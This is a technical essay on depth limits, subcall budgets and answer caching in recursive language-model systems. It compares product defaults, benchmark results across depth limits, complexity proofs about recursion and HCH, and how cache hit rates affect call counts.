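Ought tried budgets in Mosaic, a web app in which people answer a question by splitting it into subquestions. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. Each workspace had a time budget, generally 90 seconds. Time worked there was deducted from the budget, and a person who asked a subquestion could give it some of that time.

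The participants had not settled whether to use all their time or return what they couldn't use well. Programs that use models need a rule for this too, since a call can return unused budget only if it stops early. Ought also came to suspect that the 90-second limit made people frantic and the problems harder than necessary. It grew more optimistic about limiting how much each workspace could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. A character limit forces people to pass on small pieces without hurrying them, but it doesn't cap the number of workspaces.

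Ought's participants took at least 1 to 2 hours to answer questions by decomposition that take one person 5 to 10 minutes, or roughly 12 times as long. Ought did not specify whether this was elapsed time or the participants' combined time. The groups solved only a few of the problems they attempted, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought responded by adding "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited budgets, who answered the subquestions least useful for testing whether decomposition works.

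These were exploratory sessions with people who were still learning the method, so the figure is a poor guide to what models will need. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on OOLONG, a recursive run with depth 1 cost $0.43 on average, against $0.14 for a plain GPT-5 call. On a variant that requires comparing pairs of entries, the costs were $0.33 and $0.16. If a tree of calls fails on the budget of a single call, the budget may have been too small.

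### Defaults in late 2026

Deployed systems have either low depth limits or no visible limit, and these settings change within months. The table compares the recursive language model with three products from OpenAI and Anthropic, based on the companies' documentation. OpenAI's Agents API lets developers build their own agents.

| System | Source and date | Depth limit | Limit on subcalls at once | Limit on total subcalls |
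|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive language model | Zhang and colleagues, May 2026 | 1 by default | Runs them one at a time | None per turn |
| Codex | OpenAI, 17 June 2026 | 1 by default | 6 open threads | None listed |
| Codex | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | None listed | Default chosen by Codex | None listed |
| Agents API | OpenAI, 27 October 2026 | None listed | 6, not counting the coordinator | None listed |
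| Claude Code | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 | 3 by default | 20 by default | None |

In June, OpenAI advised users to keep Codex's depth at 1 unless they needed recursion. It warned that with a higher limit, a broad instruction to delegate could lead to repeated fan-out, and that the cap on open threads would not remove the cost risk. By September the documentation no longer listed the depth setting, so it is unclear whether Codex still has a fixed limit. By then Codex could also start subagents if a project's instruction file included instructions to do so, whereas in June the user had to ask explicitly.

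Claude Code's concurrency limit of 20 doesn't apply in sessions that use a mode called ultracode, and resuming a finished subagent takes up a place without checking the limit. Users can change both this limit and the depth limit, and setting the depth limit to 1 turns nesting off.

Both coding agents let users choose cheaper models for subagents, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends models such as Haiku for controlling costs. But by default, user-defined nested subagents run on their parent's model, as do Codex subagents. The lowest level of the tree, which usually has the most calls, can therefore run on the most expensive model.

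Anyone who wants a cap on the total has to add it. In Claude Code, one way would be a hook, a script that runs before each tool call and can block it. The script would count attempts to start a subagent and block any beyond a chosen number. Hooks in the settings file also run inside subagents, so the count would include subagents that other subagents start.

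## Testing whether another level of recursion pays

A product's default depth limit is a poor guide to how much depth a task needs. A direct test is to run the same tasks at limits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the same models, prompt and budget. For each run, the program should record whether the answer was right, what the run cost, how long it took and how deep the call tree went. If no run with a limit of 3 went past depth 1, any difference in score between limits of 1 and 3 is most likely due to chance.

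The test should include depth 0 because it keeps the programming environment and removes only the subcalls. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder on questions from CodeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about code repositories. A plain call scored 20%, partly because some repositories didn't fit in the context window. The model scored 66% at depth 0 and 56% at depth 1, so adding subcalls lowered the score by 10 points. Comparing only the plain call with depth 1 would have made subcalls appear to raise it by 36 points.

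A small test set can't reliably show a small difference between two depth limits. When both run on the same tasks, only the tasks where their results differ help show which is better. If depth 2 solves six of 50 tasks that depth 1 missed, and misses four that depth 1 solved, it scores four points higher. But if each depth were equally likely to win each of those ten tasks, depth 2 would still win at least six of them 38% of the time. If two depths disagree on a fifth of the tasks, it takes about 320 tasks before a five-point gain is twice its standard error. At GPT-5's average costs on OOLONG, running all four limits costs about $120 for 50 tasks and about $770 for 320.

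### The recursive language model at four depths

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison with two models and four benchmarks:

- CodeQA has repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- BrowseComp+ asks questions whose answers depend on several documents out of 1,000. They used 150 questions.
- OOLONG has 50 tasks, each with a list of about 131,000 tokens. The model has to work out a category for nearly every entry and then combine the results.
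- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 queries on lists of about 32,000 tokens. A typical query asks for all pairs of users who meet some condition. The score, F1, is high only if the model lists most of the right pairs and few wrong ones.

The table gives the score at each depth limit, with the mean cost of a run in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
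| GPT-5, BrowseComp+ | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 ($0.18) | 56.0 ($0.92) | 54.0 ($1.88) | 44.0 ($1.65) |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp+ | 46.0 ($0.82) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 68.7 ($1.10) |
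| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 ($0.32) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 32.0 ($0.80) |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 ($1.77) | 23.1 ($1.02) | 19.0 ($1.61) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs provides the strongest case for deeper recursion. The score rises at every step, from 43.9 to 76.0, and the setting with no subcalls costs the most. Code can form the pairs, but it can't identify what kind of question an entry contains. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a model without subcalls had to use keyword rules for this, while a model with subcalls could use them to read and label the entries. However, the sample is only twenty queries, and costs vary widely between runs, with standard deviations from $0.20 to $1.16.

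On the other benchmarks, GPT-5 gains little from going past depth 1. The apparent rise and fall in its CodeQA scores reflects a difference of at most four tasks out of 50.

Even with a branching factor of 2, a full tree has 3 calls at depth 1 and 15 at depth 3. GPT-5's mean cost on OOLONG-Pairs rose by less than a fifth between those depth limits, so its runs can't have filled the trees they were allowed. The model may not have used the extra levels, and the calls below the root ran on the cheaper GPT-5-mini. A subcall with its own Python session can also search its text with code and read only part of it. With better answers from its subcalls, the root may also have repeated fewer questions. It is unclear how much each of these limited the increase in cost.

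Zhang and colleagues report the same mean cost ($0.51) and standard deviation ($0.54) for GPT-5 at depth 3 on both BrowseComp+ and OOLONG. One of the entries may be a copying mistake, because the two benchmarks are very different.

To decide whether a level is worth buying, it helps to put a price on the improvement:

price of one more right answer = extra mean cost per task / extra share of tasks solved

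For Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp+, raising the depth limit from 1 to 2 added $0.21 per task and improved the score by 23.3 percentage points, so each additional right answer cost about $0.90. For GPT-5 on OOLONG, the same change added $0.67 per task and improved the score by half a point, or about $134 for the equivalent of one more right answer. The second figure is very uncertain, because a few expensive runs raised the mean cost and a half-point gain is well within chance. Even so, the result gives no reason to choose depth 2 for that task.

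### Why Qwen3-Coder got worse with depth

Qwen3-Coder solved 33 of the 50 CodeQA tasks at depth 0 and 22 at depth 3, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean cost rose tenfold over the first two increases in depth.

Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder made much more often than GPT-5 in their depth-1 runs, even in runs that ended with the right answer. From depth 2 on, subcalls also write code, so each can fail in the same way and return a bad result to the call above it.

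A run on OOLONG-Pairs shows that control errors can waste good subcalls even when the code works. The task was to list all pairs of users who had each asked a certain kind of question. Qwen3-Coder, the root model, sent the 787 questions to subcalls in batches of 100, collected the qualifying users and built the list of pairs in its first step. It then failed to return the list in the required form. It checked the result and repeated the process five times with new subcalls. It finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

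Syntax errors can't be the whole explanation, because the same model answered 102 of 150 BrowseComp+ questions at depth 2, up from 67 at depth 1. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Qwen3-Coder's score falls only from 43.2 at depth 0 to 41.5 at depth 3, because a large gain on one benchmark offsets most of the large losses on two others. Perhaps a search through 1,000 documents can still succeed if some subcalls fail, as long as one of them finds the right passage, whereas a count over a whole list is wrong if any batch fails.

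Roy and colleagues found some evidence that control code is to blame. Their fixed program beat the ordinary recursive language model in 29 of 36 comparisons of model and task. The average gain reached 21.9 points for weak models and 18.6 for medium ones. However, their program also chose the splits and merged the results in code, so the gain doesn't come only from avoiding syntax errors.

Better instructions may improve results with less computation than another level of recursion. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems with interdependent parts. The plain model scored 38.7%, and a recursive language model with depth 1 scored 50.6%. Adding hints on how to split the problems raised the recursive model's score to 65.6% with the same depth limit. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding hints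 raised it to 32.0%. Poor results in a depth test may therefore be due to the prompt rather than the depth.

Prompts also have to suit the model. Zhang and colleagues had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many subcalls, because without the warning it made thousands for basic tasks. GPT-5 didn't need the warning. A result for one model is weak evidence about another, so the test needs repeating when the model changes.

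### A reproduction in which depth 2 was slower and less accurate

Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* used two other models to compare a plain call with recursion at depth 1 and depth 2. Wang ran each setting once on 20 tasks. The retrieval task was to find a number hidden in a long, unrelated text. The OOLONG lists were 1,024 to 65,536 tokens long, shorter than those Zhang and colleagues used.

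| Model and task | Plain call | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, retrieval | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, retrieval | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

On retrieval, DeepSeek solved 20 tasks with a plain call, 17 at depth 1 and 14 at depth 2. If the plain call and depth 2 were equally good, six differences all in the same direction would happen about once in 32 tries, so recursion at depth 2 probably did hurt. It is less certain that depth 2 was worse than depth 1. DeepSeek solved three fewer tasks at depth 2, and even if those were the only tasks where the results differed, three differences in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. Wang argues that the effects are large enough not to need significance tests. That seems right for the scaffold's overall harm, but not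 for the additional harm from the second level.

One of the failures at depth 2 suggests the mechanism. Asked for the "special magic numbers for unknown" in the text, DeepSeek answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. It had answered from memory rather than from the text. The odd wording may have contributed, but a subcall that received the question without the text would have had only memory to go on.

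The plain DeepSeek score of 0% on OOLONG is misleading. Wang inspected the outputs and found that the model had got the answers but wrapped them in long explanations, while the scoring required a fixed form such as "Answer: number". The jump to 42.1% at depth 1 is therefore weak evidence that subcalls helped the model reason. Kimi's plain calls scored 86.6% on the same benchmark, much higher than either recursive version. Reading the failed answers before comparing depths helps separate wrong answers from right ones in the wrong form.

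Wang also reports that time and token use increase exponentially with recursion depth. On retrieval, DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds for a plain call, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. The time therefore rose about 25-fold at the first step and 3.9-fold at the second. But the first step adds both the programming environment and a level of subcalls, and Wang had no depth-0 setting to separate their effects. Only the step from depth 1 to depth 2 isolates the effect of deeper recursion, and one comparison is not enough to establish how time grows with depth.

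Token counts, however, fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2. If the number of tokens per call stayed about the same, the second level can't have multiplied the number of calls. Dividing tokens by time gives 282 tokens per second at depth 1 and only 58 at depth 2, so most of the added time was spent on something other than producing more text. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early, which saves tokens, and that others got stuck in chains of calls that had to wait for each other. These runs didn't have the full call trees that would produce exponential growth.

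### Are the subcalls responsible for the gains?

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison, using the same two models. The next table shows how many points scores rose or fell in each team's tests when going from no subcalls to depth 1.

| Model and benchmark | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
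|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp+ | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp+ | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

In four of the six cases, the two teams disagree about whether subcalls help or hurt. They agree only on OOLONG, where a model has to understand nearly every entry, which ordinary code can't do. Even there, the gain for GPT-5 was 20 points in one study and 2.5 in the other. Differences of five or ten points on these benchmarks evidently don't replicate reliably, which is a good reason to repeat your own test before raising a limit.

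Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of the method's success. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder scored 20.0% with a plain call and 53.8% with the programming environment, and subcalls added only 6 points more. They also found that the recursive method often did worse than a plain call when the input fit easily in the context window. Recursion helped more with questions about code and structured data than with questions about documents and dialogue, where the answer depends on understanding the text as a whole.

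The proposed alternative is to run eight programs on the same question, with or without subcalls, and select one. The method keeps the programs that gave the most common answer, then favors short runs with high self-reported confidence at each step. Without subcalls, it beat the ordinary recursive language model in five of the six pairings of model and benchmark.

Since the eight programs run in parallel, the comparison is fair in waiting time, but eight runs should cost several times as much as one. Someone with a fixed budget would want to compare a deep run with as many shallow runs as the same money buys. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested only depth 1, so their results don't show whether a second or third level helps.

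*When to Use Subagents* (2026) varied the depth limit from 1 to 3, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro in an agent program called SAIGE. On two benchmarks, Deep Research Bench II and AgentIF-OneDay, letting subagents start further subagents tended to lower the score and use more tokens, as did allowing more agents. By contrast, *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports gains at depths greater than 1 for models trained to delegate, and notes that earlier work had struggled to get them. Models without this training may be poor at deciding when and what to delegate, so adding levels would give them more chances to decide badly.

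### What unlimited depth adds in theory

All of these tests stop at depth 3. Yang and colleagues studied what recursion could do with no depth limit. In their model, each call has a context of at most S tokens. A call can pause, start a subcall with a fresh context and receive only the subcall's answer. Paused contexts are stored separately and don't count toward the active call's limit, so the stored text can total far more than S tokens.

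They proved what each design can solve, up to constant factors. The last column applies when S may grow polynomially with the input length, for example as its square.

| Design | Problems it can solve with contexts of length S | With polynomial S |
|---|---|---|
| One growing context, no subcalls | Those that take about S steps, and none beyond roughly S² | P (polynomial time) |
| Repeated summarizing, or recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need about S units of memory | PSPACE (polynomial memory) |
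| Recursion to any depth | Those that take up to 2^(cS) steps, for a constant c | EXPTIME (exponential time) |

A fixed depth adds so little because only one chain of calls has to exist at a time. If each context holds 1,000 tokens and the depth limit is 3, a program that finishes each subcall before starting the next never stores more than four contexts, or 4,000 tokens. A single model with room for a few thousand tokens of notes could do the same work by repeatedly summarizing its progress and deleting the rest. Raising the limit from 3 to 10 increases the memory needed, but it is still a fixed multiple of S.

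Without a depth limit, the chain of paused calls can serve as a huge memory. The proof uses about one level of recursion for each step of the computer it simulates, as Hubinger's proof about weak HCH does. Each call needs only the input, a few returned values and the step number. Numbering a million steps takes 20 binary digits, so the contexts stay short even when the chain is long. Without stored answers, the number of calls also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

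Yang and colleagues also proved that a more elaborate controller with the same limits on memory per call and on depth can't do better in general. So the difference between fixed and unlimited depth doesn't come from their simple way of passing questions and answers. Researchers widely believe that EXPTIME contains problems outside PSPACE, but no one has proved it.

### Why a particular task may not need depth

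The theorem compares whole classes of problems, including the hardest ones, as inputs grow, so it doesn't show that any particular task needs deep recursion. A task needs deep recursion only if it requires more working memory than a model can keep by summarizing, and many long tasks don't. For example, a search through every possible answer can take an exponential number of steps while the model remembers only the current candidate. If the model keeps good notes, such a search can run with a fixed depth or no recursion.

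Yang and colleagues also count everything a call's controller stores toward the limit on that call, whereas the Python session of a recursive language model can hold far more than the context window. Their description of shallow systems of this kind as no more powerful than summarizing is true only if the limit includes the contents of the session. With 8.3 million tokens in a variable, even a run without subcalls has a great deal of memory outside the model.

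The theorem also assumes that the context is at least as long as the input, so it doesn't cover inputs that don't fit, which is the problem that led Zhang and colleagues to recursion. Yang and colleagues make the related point that a call still needs access to the right passage to find a fact in a long text, and recursion alone doesn't provide that access.

The proof shows only that a suitable model exists. Training may not produce such a model, and GPT-5 may not behave like one. The proof also puts no limit on the number of calls, whereas a program limited to 1,000 calls can't run an exponentially long computation, whatever its depth limit. For such a program, deeper recursion is worthwhile only if it helps in some other way, for example by keeping each context short enough for the model to make fewer mistakes.

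### The SAT and Go experiments

Yang and colleagues looked for such benefits in two experiments with trained models. This section considers how much we can learn about depth from the results, and a later section returns to fine-tuned recursive models.

The first used satisfiability (SAT) puzzles written as short stories, for example about which of five scientists will join a project. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on examples of the recursive search described earlier. Every subcall saw the original puzzle and the choices made so far. The training puzzles were easy, with 4 to 19 conditions, or medium, with 20 to 30. The test used 100 puzzles of each difficulty, plus 100 hard ones with 31 to 50 conditions.

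| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98 | 95 | 64 |

A small model beat much larger ones, and did better than guessing on puzzles harder than any it had trained on. But the small model had learned a search procedure from worked examples, while the larger ones had only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from that of training. SAT also doesn't need deep recursion in theory, because a search only has to store the puzzle, one set of choices, and which alternatives it has tried.

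The Go experiment is better controlled. The task was to decide whether the player to move on a 4 × 4 board can force a win. An exact solver produced a proof for each position. One winning move is enough to prove a win, but proving a loss means refuting every legal move. The team trained three copies of the same small network, with 3.18 million parameters, on the same proofs in different formats. One copy processed the whole proof as a single growing text. Another used PENCIL, a method that erases finished parts of the reasoning and keeps their results. The recursive copy worked on each position in a separate context and received only "win" or "lose" from deeper calls.

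The main measure was whether the network predicted every token of the proof correctly when given the correct text before each one. For the harder test, the team trained on the shortest proofs and tested on the longest. The average length in the single-text format was 677 tokens in training and 6,956 in testing.

| Measure | Single text | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof correct, similar positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
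| Whole proof correct, longer proofs | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Final answer correct, similar positions | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Final answer correct with a valid proof, similar positions | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

Comparing only the final answers would have hidden most of the difference, because with two possible answers a network can often be right without a valid proof. In the harder test, the recursive format used an average of 316 contexts per proof. If every proof used that many and errors were independent, each context would have to be right about 99.7% of the time for 38.5% of the proofs to be entirely right.

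Yang and colleagues chose Go because, generalized to boards of any size, it is an exponential-time problem under some rules. But a 4 × 4 board has at most 3^16 (about 43 million) arrangements of stones, and a computer can store the result for each, so this board doesn't require unlimited depth either. Neither experiment varied the depth limit. Both compared recursion with other ways of working, so they don't show whether a limit of 10 would have done as well as no limit.

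The gain in Go more likely comes from each context leaving out everything irrelevant to the current question. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this and found that a model trained on single texts catches up with a recursive one if there is enough data and the test problems resemble the training problems. On somewhat longer problems, its accuracy drops sharply, while the recursive model stays accurate. The single-text model can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier result that happens to equal the final answer in the training problems. A recursive model's context leaves out that earlier result unless the current question needs it.

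The choice of test tasks can determine whether recursion appears to help. If all the tasks are about as long as the examples used to write the prompt or train the model, recursion may seem to add nothing. If the program will have to handle tasks several times longer than those examples, the test set should include some.

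## Storing the answers to repeated subquestions

When a task does benefit from more depth, one way to afford it is to stop answering the same question twice. *Caching*, or memoization, stores each answer under the question that produced it. Ought gives the procedure: save every response with its input, and check the saved responses before making a new call. In outline:

```
ask(question, material):
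    key = everything that can affect the answer
    if key is in the store:
        return store[key]
    answer = result of a new call, which may ask subquestions
    store[key] = answer
    return answer
```

A cache hit saves the repeated call and every subcall it would have made. In a full tree with b = 5 and a depth of 4, a hit on one of the root's subquestions saves 156 calls, while a hit at the lowest level saves one.

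Caching reduces the number of calls needed to compute 333 × 5019 from ten to six. The root call splits 333 into 300, 30 and 3, and makes one call for each part. Each of these three calls sets aside any zeros and then needs the products 3 × 5000 and 3 × 19. With a cache, the program computes each product once and reuses it for the other two calls. The number of calls therefore depends on the number of distinct questions. If no level has more than q distinct questions, a tree of depth d needs at most 1 + qd calls, which grows linearly with depth.

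Running calls in parallel can undo the saving. If the calls for 300, 30 and 3 start together, 3 × 5000 is not yet in the store, so all three compute it. To prevent this, the program can store a placeholder when it starts a call, and later calls with the same question can wait for that result. Ought's Patchwork does something similar by recording which results are pending and which contexts are waiting for them. With placeholders, a call would wait forever if its question came up again inside its own subtree, so the program should check for that and return an error.

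### When a stored answer is safe to reuse

A stored answer is safe to reuse if it depends only on what the call sees and the cache key includes everything the call sees. Patchwork assumes that the person answering is "a pure function from contexts to actions", meaning that the same context always leads to the same action. Models that sample their answers don't meet this condition exactly, and if a call can search the web, its answer also depends on what the web contains that day.

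A cache key usually needs more than the question's wording. "How many of these entries ask about a place?" has one answer for lines 1 to 100 and another for lines 101 to 200, so the key must also include the lines. In Yang and colleagues' Go experiment, a position consists of the board, the player to move and the state of *ko*, a rule against certain immediate recaptures. A cache keyed only on the board could return "win" for the wrong player.

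Cache keys are easier to get right when each call's prompt is self-contained. One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts instructs the model to copy each subquestion word for word and include every earlier result it depends on, because the subcall has no access to the wider problem. If one of those results changes, the prompt changes too, and the program correctly makes a new call.

Whether a stored answer can be reused also depends on settings outside the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Caching* documents the cache in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The cache key contains the model's name and address, the whole message history, the generation settings, the available tools and the repetition number. Some model names are aliases that providers later point to a newer version, so a cache can keep returning the old model's answers under the same name. UK AISI recommends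 using a model name with an explicit version.

Stored answers in Inspect expire after a week by default, but answers based on live data may need a much shorter limit. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested a ten-minute limit on stored search results, using records from a question-answering agent. The cache eliminated 35.2% of redundant searches and saved 27 hours of search time, or 19.3% of the total. These searches were tool requests rather than model calls, but the same trade-off between savings and freshness applies to stored model answers.

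In a call tree, the remaining budget and depth can affect an answer too. Ought suggested rounding visible budgets to the nearest power of 10, as Christiano had done in some implementations, so that otherwise identical questions with similar budgets can share an answer. Calls with 812 and 1,130 units left would both be given the figure 1,000. An answer produced at the depth limit may also be worse than one that used subcalls. The program can record the depth and budget available for each answer and reuse the answer only for calls with no more of either. Failed calls should not be stored. Promptfoo, a tool for testing prompts, doesn't cache errors, so a retry runs the call again.

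Voting needs separate answers to the same question, but a simple cache returns the same answer each time. Dai, Jia and Bouras (2025) warn in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* that reused answers are no longer statistically independent, which undermines retries and estimates of uncertainty. In the tree with three votes per question and shared subanswers, if the cache key left out the vote's number, the second and third votes would be copies of the first. Calls would fall from 2,343 to 781, but the chance of a right final answer would fall from 79% to 0.04%, and every vote would look unanimous. Inspect and Promptfoo avoid this by storing each repetition separately. lmms-eval's *Response Cache*, part of a toolkit for evaluating multimodal models, reuses only deterministic responses, which is safe but saves no calls in a tree where every response is sampled. Reusing a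 sampled answer is reasonable when a program needs only one, although a wrong answer then gets reused too.

### Simulating a computer with weak HCH

Hubinger's proof about weak HCH uses a tree in which nearly every question is a repeat. The tree simulates a *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has an endless tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head over one cell, and a current state from a fixed list. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all.

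The obvious method is to write the Turing machine's whole tape into each question. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an earlier post by Hubinger, does this by having each person carry out one step and pass the new tape to the next person. The result is a chain with one call per step and no branching, but the tape has to fit in a message. A computation of exponential length can fill an exponentially long tape, which won't fit in plain text of bounded length. Pointers to the tape would remove this problem.

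The later proof never writes out the tape. Instead, it uses two kinds of question:

- A *state question* asks for the machine's state after step i and the symbol under its head.
- A *cell question* asks for the symbol a given number of cells to the left or right of the head after step i.

To answer a state question for step i, the human asks the state question for step i − 1 and two cell questions about the head's neighbors at that step. She can then work out the machine's move and the symbol that ends up under the head. To answer a cell question for step i, she first asks the state question for step i − 1, which tells her how the head moved. If the cell was under the head at step i − 1, she can work out what the machine wrote there. Otherwise, she asks about the same cell one step earlier. (Hubinger's text returns the old symbol for the cell under the head, which looks like a mistake, but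 correcting it adds no calls.) Questions about step 0 need no subquestions, because the human knows the starting state and the tape starts blank.

Let A(i) be the largest number of calls that a state question for step i can cause, including its own, and let B(i) be the same for a cell question. Then

A(i) = 1 + A(i−1) + 2B(i−1)

B(i) = 1 + A(i−1) + B(i−1)

with A(0) = B(0) = 1. After one step the values are 4 and 3, after two steps 11 and 8, and each further step multiplies them by about 2.4.

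With a cache, only distinct questions count. A state question for step n leads to questions about at most three cells at step n − 1, five at step n − 2, seven at step n − 3 and so on, if the state question counts as the one about the head's own cell. The total is at most

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

| Steps simulated | Calls without a cache, at most | Calls with a cache, at most |
|---|---|---|
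| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 168 | 36 |
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 20 | 93,222,357 | 441 |
| 50 | about 2.8 × 10^19 | 2,601 |

The maximum for 20 steps is far below the earlier figure of 5.2 billion because each cell question has only two subquestions. At 6.4 cents a call, the 93 million calls would cost $6 million, and the 441 distinct ones would cost $28.

If the head never moves, the simulation without a cache makes exactly the maximum number of calls, but there are only three distinct questions at each earlier step. With a cache, ten steps then take 31 calls.

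The root question is about the machine's state at a step by which it must have halted, and a halted machine's state doesn't change. The amount of computation therefore depends on the bound the human chooses. If she can only guarantee that a machine halts within 50 steps, a run that halts after 10 steps still requires as much computation as one that halts after 50.

A cache doesn't shorten the longest chain of questions, so a 50-step simulation still has about 50 levels. A program can avoid this deep recursion by working forward. It answers all the possible questions for step 0, then step 1, and so on, so that each call finds the answers it needs in the cache. No call has to start another, so a depth limit of 1 is enough. This method is called dynamic programming. It only works if the program can list the necessary questions in advance, which is easy when simulating a Turing machine but rarely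 possible when a model decides how to split a question.

### Why an exponential can remain

Yang and colleagues' proof repeats itself in much the same way. Their model asks separately for the machine's state, the head's position, the symbol under the head and the contents of a given cell. If V(t) is the larger of the costs of a state question and a position question for step t, and C(t) is the cost of a cell question, their analysis gives

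V(t) ≤ 3V(t−1) + C(t−1) + constant

and the same bound for C(t). If V and C are about equal, each step at most quadruples the cost, so T steps take up to about 4^T calls. With a cache, the count is roughly T² at most, since the distinct questions are mainly about one cell at one step.

The next table relates these figures to context length. Each call has to store the step number, and each extra binary digit doubles the number of steps the call can count.

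| Binary digits in the step number | Steps T | Calls without a cache, up to about | Calls with a cache, up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10^19 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10^616 | 1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10^631,306 | 1.1 trillion |

T is exponential in the context length, so the cost without a cache, 4^T, is doubly exponential in that length. The cost with a cache, T², is only singly exponential. More generally, a context of S bits can have only 2^S different contents, so if an answer depends only on the context, a tree of any depth has at most 2^S different questions of that length.

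The cache has to cover every kind of question that repeats. Yang and colleagues mention storing the answers to state questions, but that isn't enough. To answer a position question, the program needs the previous position twice, once directly and once to find the symbol under the head. Unless the program stores positions too, the number of position questions still at least doubles with each step.

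Even with a complete cache, simulating a million steps would take the 1.1 trillion calls in the last row, which would cost about $880 million at Claude Haiku 5.5's price of $0.0008 per call. An ordinary processor can run a million steps in a fraction of a second. Because each step depends on the one before, the simulation would also take about eight months at 20 seconds per call, even if everything else ran in parallel.

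No cache can make all such simulations feasible. Some problems provably require exponential time, so if each call does only a polynomial amount of work, the number of calls must be exponential. A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, nobody could build the optimal models in the proofs about HCH and related proposals. Safety arguments about optimal models would then not cover the systems that people do build. Another commenter agreed that trained models won't be optimal, but thought it still useful to know what an optimal one would do. The proofs don't help with estimating a budget, because they assume that consulting the model takes little computation.

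### What hit rate a tree needs

Most programs can't count their distinct questions beforehand, but they can measure how often the cache has an answer. Suppose every call asks b subquestions and the *hit rate*, h, is the share answered from the cache. Each call then causes

b × (1 − h)

new calls on average. This is the *effective branching factor*, and it takes the place of b in the formula for the size of the tree. With b = 5, a hit rate of 50% leaves 2.5, so the tree still grows exponentially, only more slowly.

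| Hit rate (b = 5) | Effective branching factor | Calls at depth 4 | Calls at depth 6 | Calls at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 781 | 19,531 | 12,207,031 |
| 34% | 3.3 | 170 | 1,853 | 219,748 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 64 | 406 | 15,894 |
| 80% | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The exponential growth stops only when the effective branching factor is 1 or less, which requires a hit rate of at least 1 − 1/b. That is 50% for b = 2, 80% for b = 5 and 90% for b = 10. Below this threshold, a cache adds a limited number of levels. With a limit of 1,000 calls and b = 5, a 50% hit rate raises the maximum depth from 4 to 6.

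Few published hit rates come from recursive call trees. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports that an agent for diagnosing cloud incidents needs 16 calls on average, and that exact-match caching answered about 34% of its calls. At the same hit rate, a tree with b = 5 would have an effective branching factor of 3.3.

Cache hit rates can be much higher when a task has a regular structure. In *SODIUM* (2026), an agent fills in tables with data from the web and can reuse what it found for neighboring cells. Its cache supplied 1,545 of 2,149 cells, or 71.9%. These cells still cost an average of $0.18 or $0.25 each, depending on the direction of reuse, and the accuracies for the two directions were 89.2% and 93.7%.

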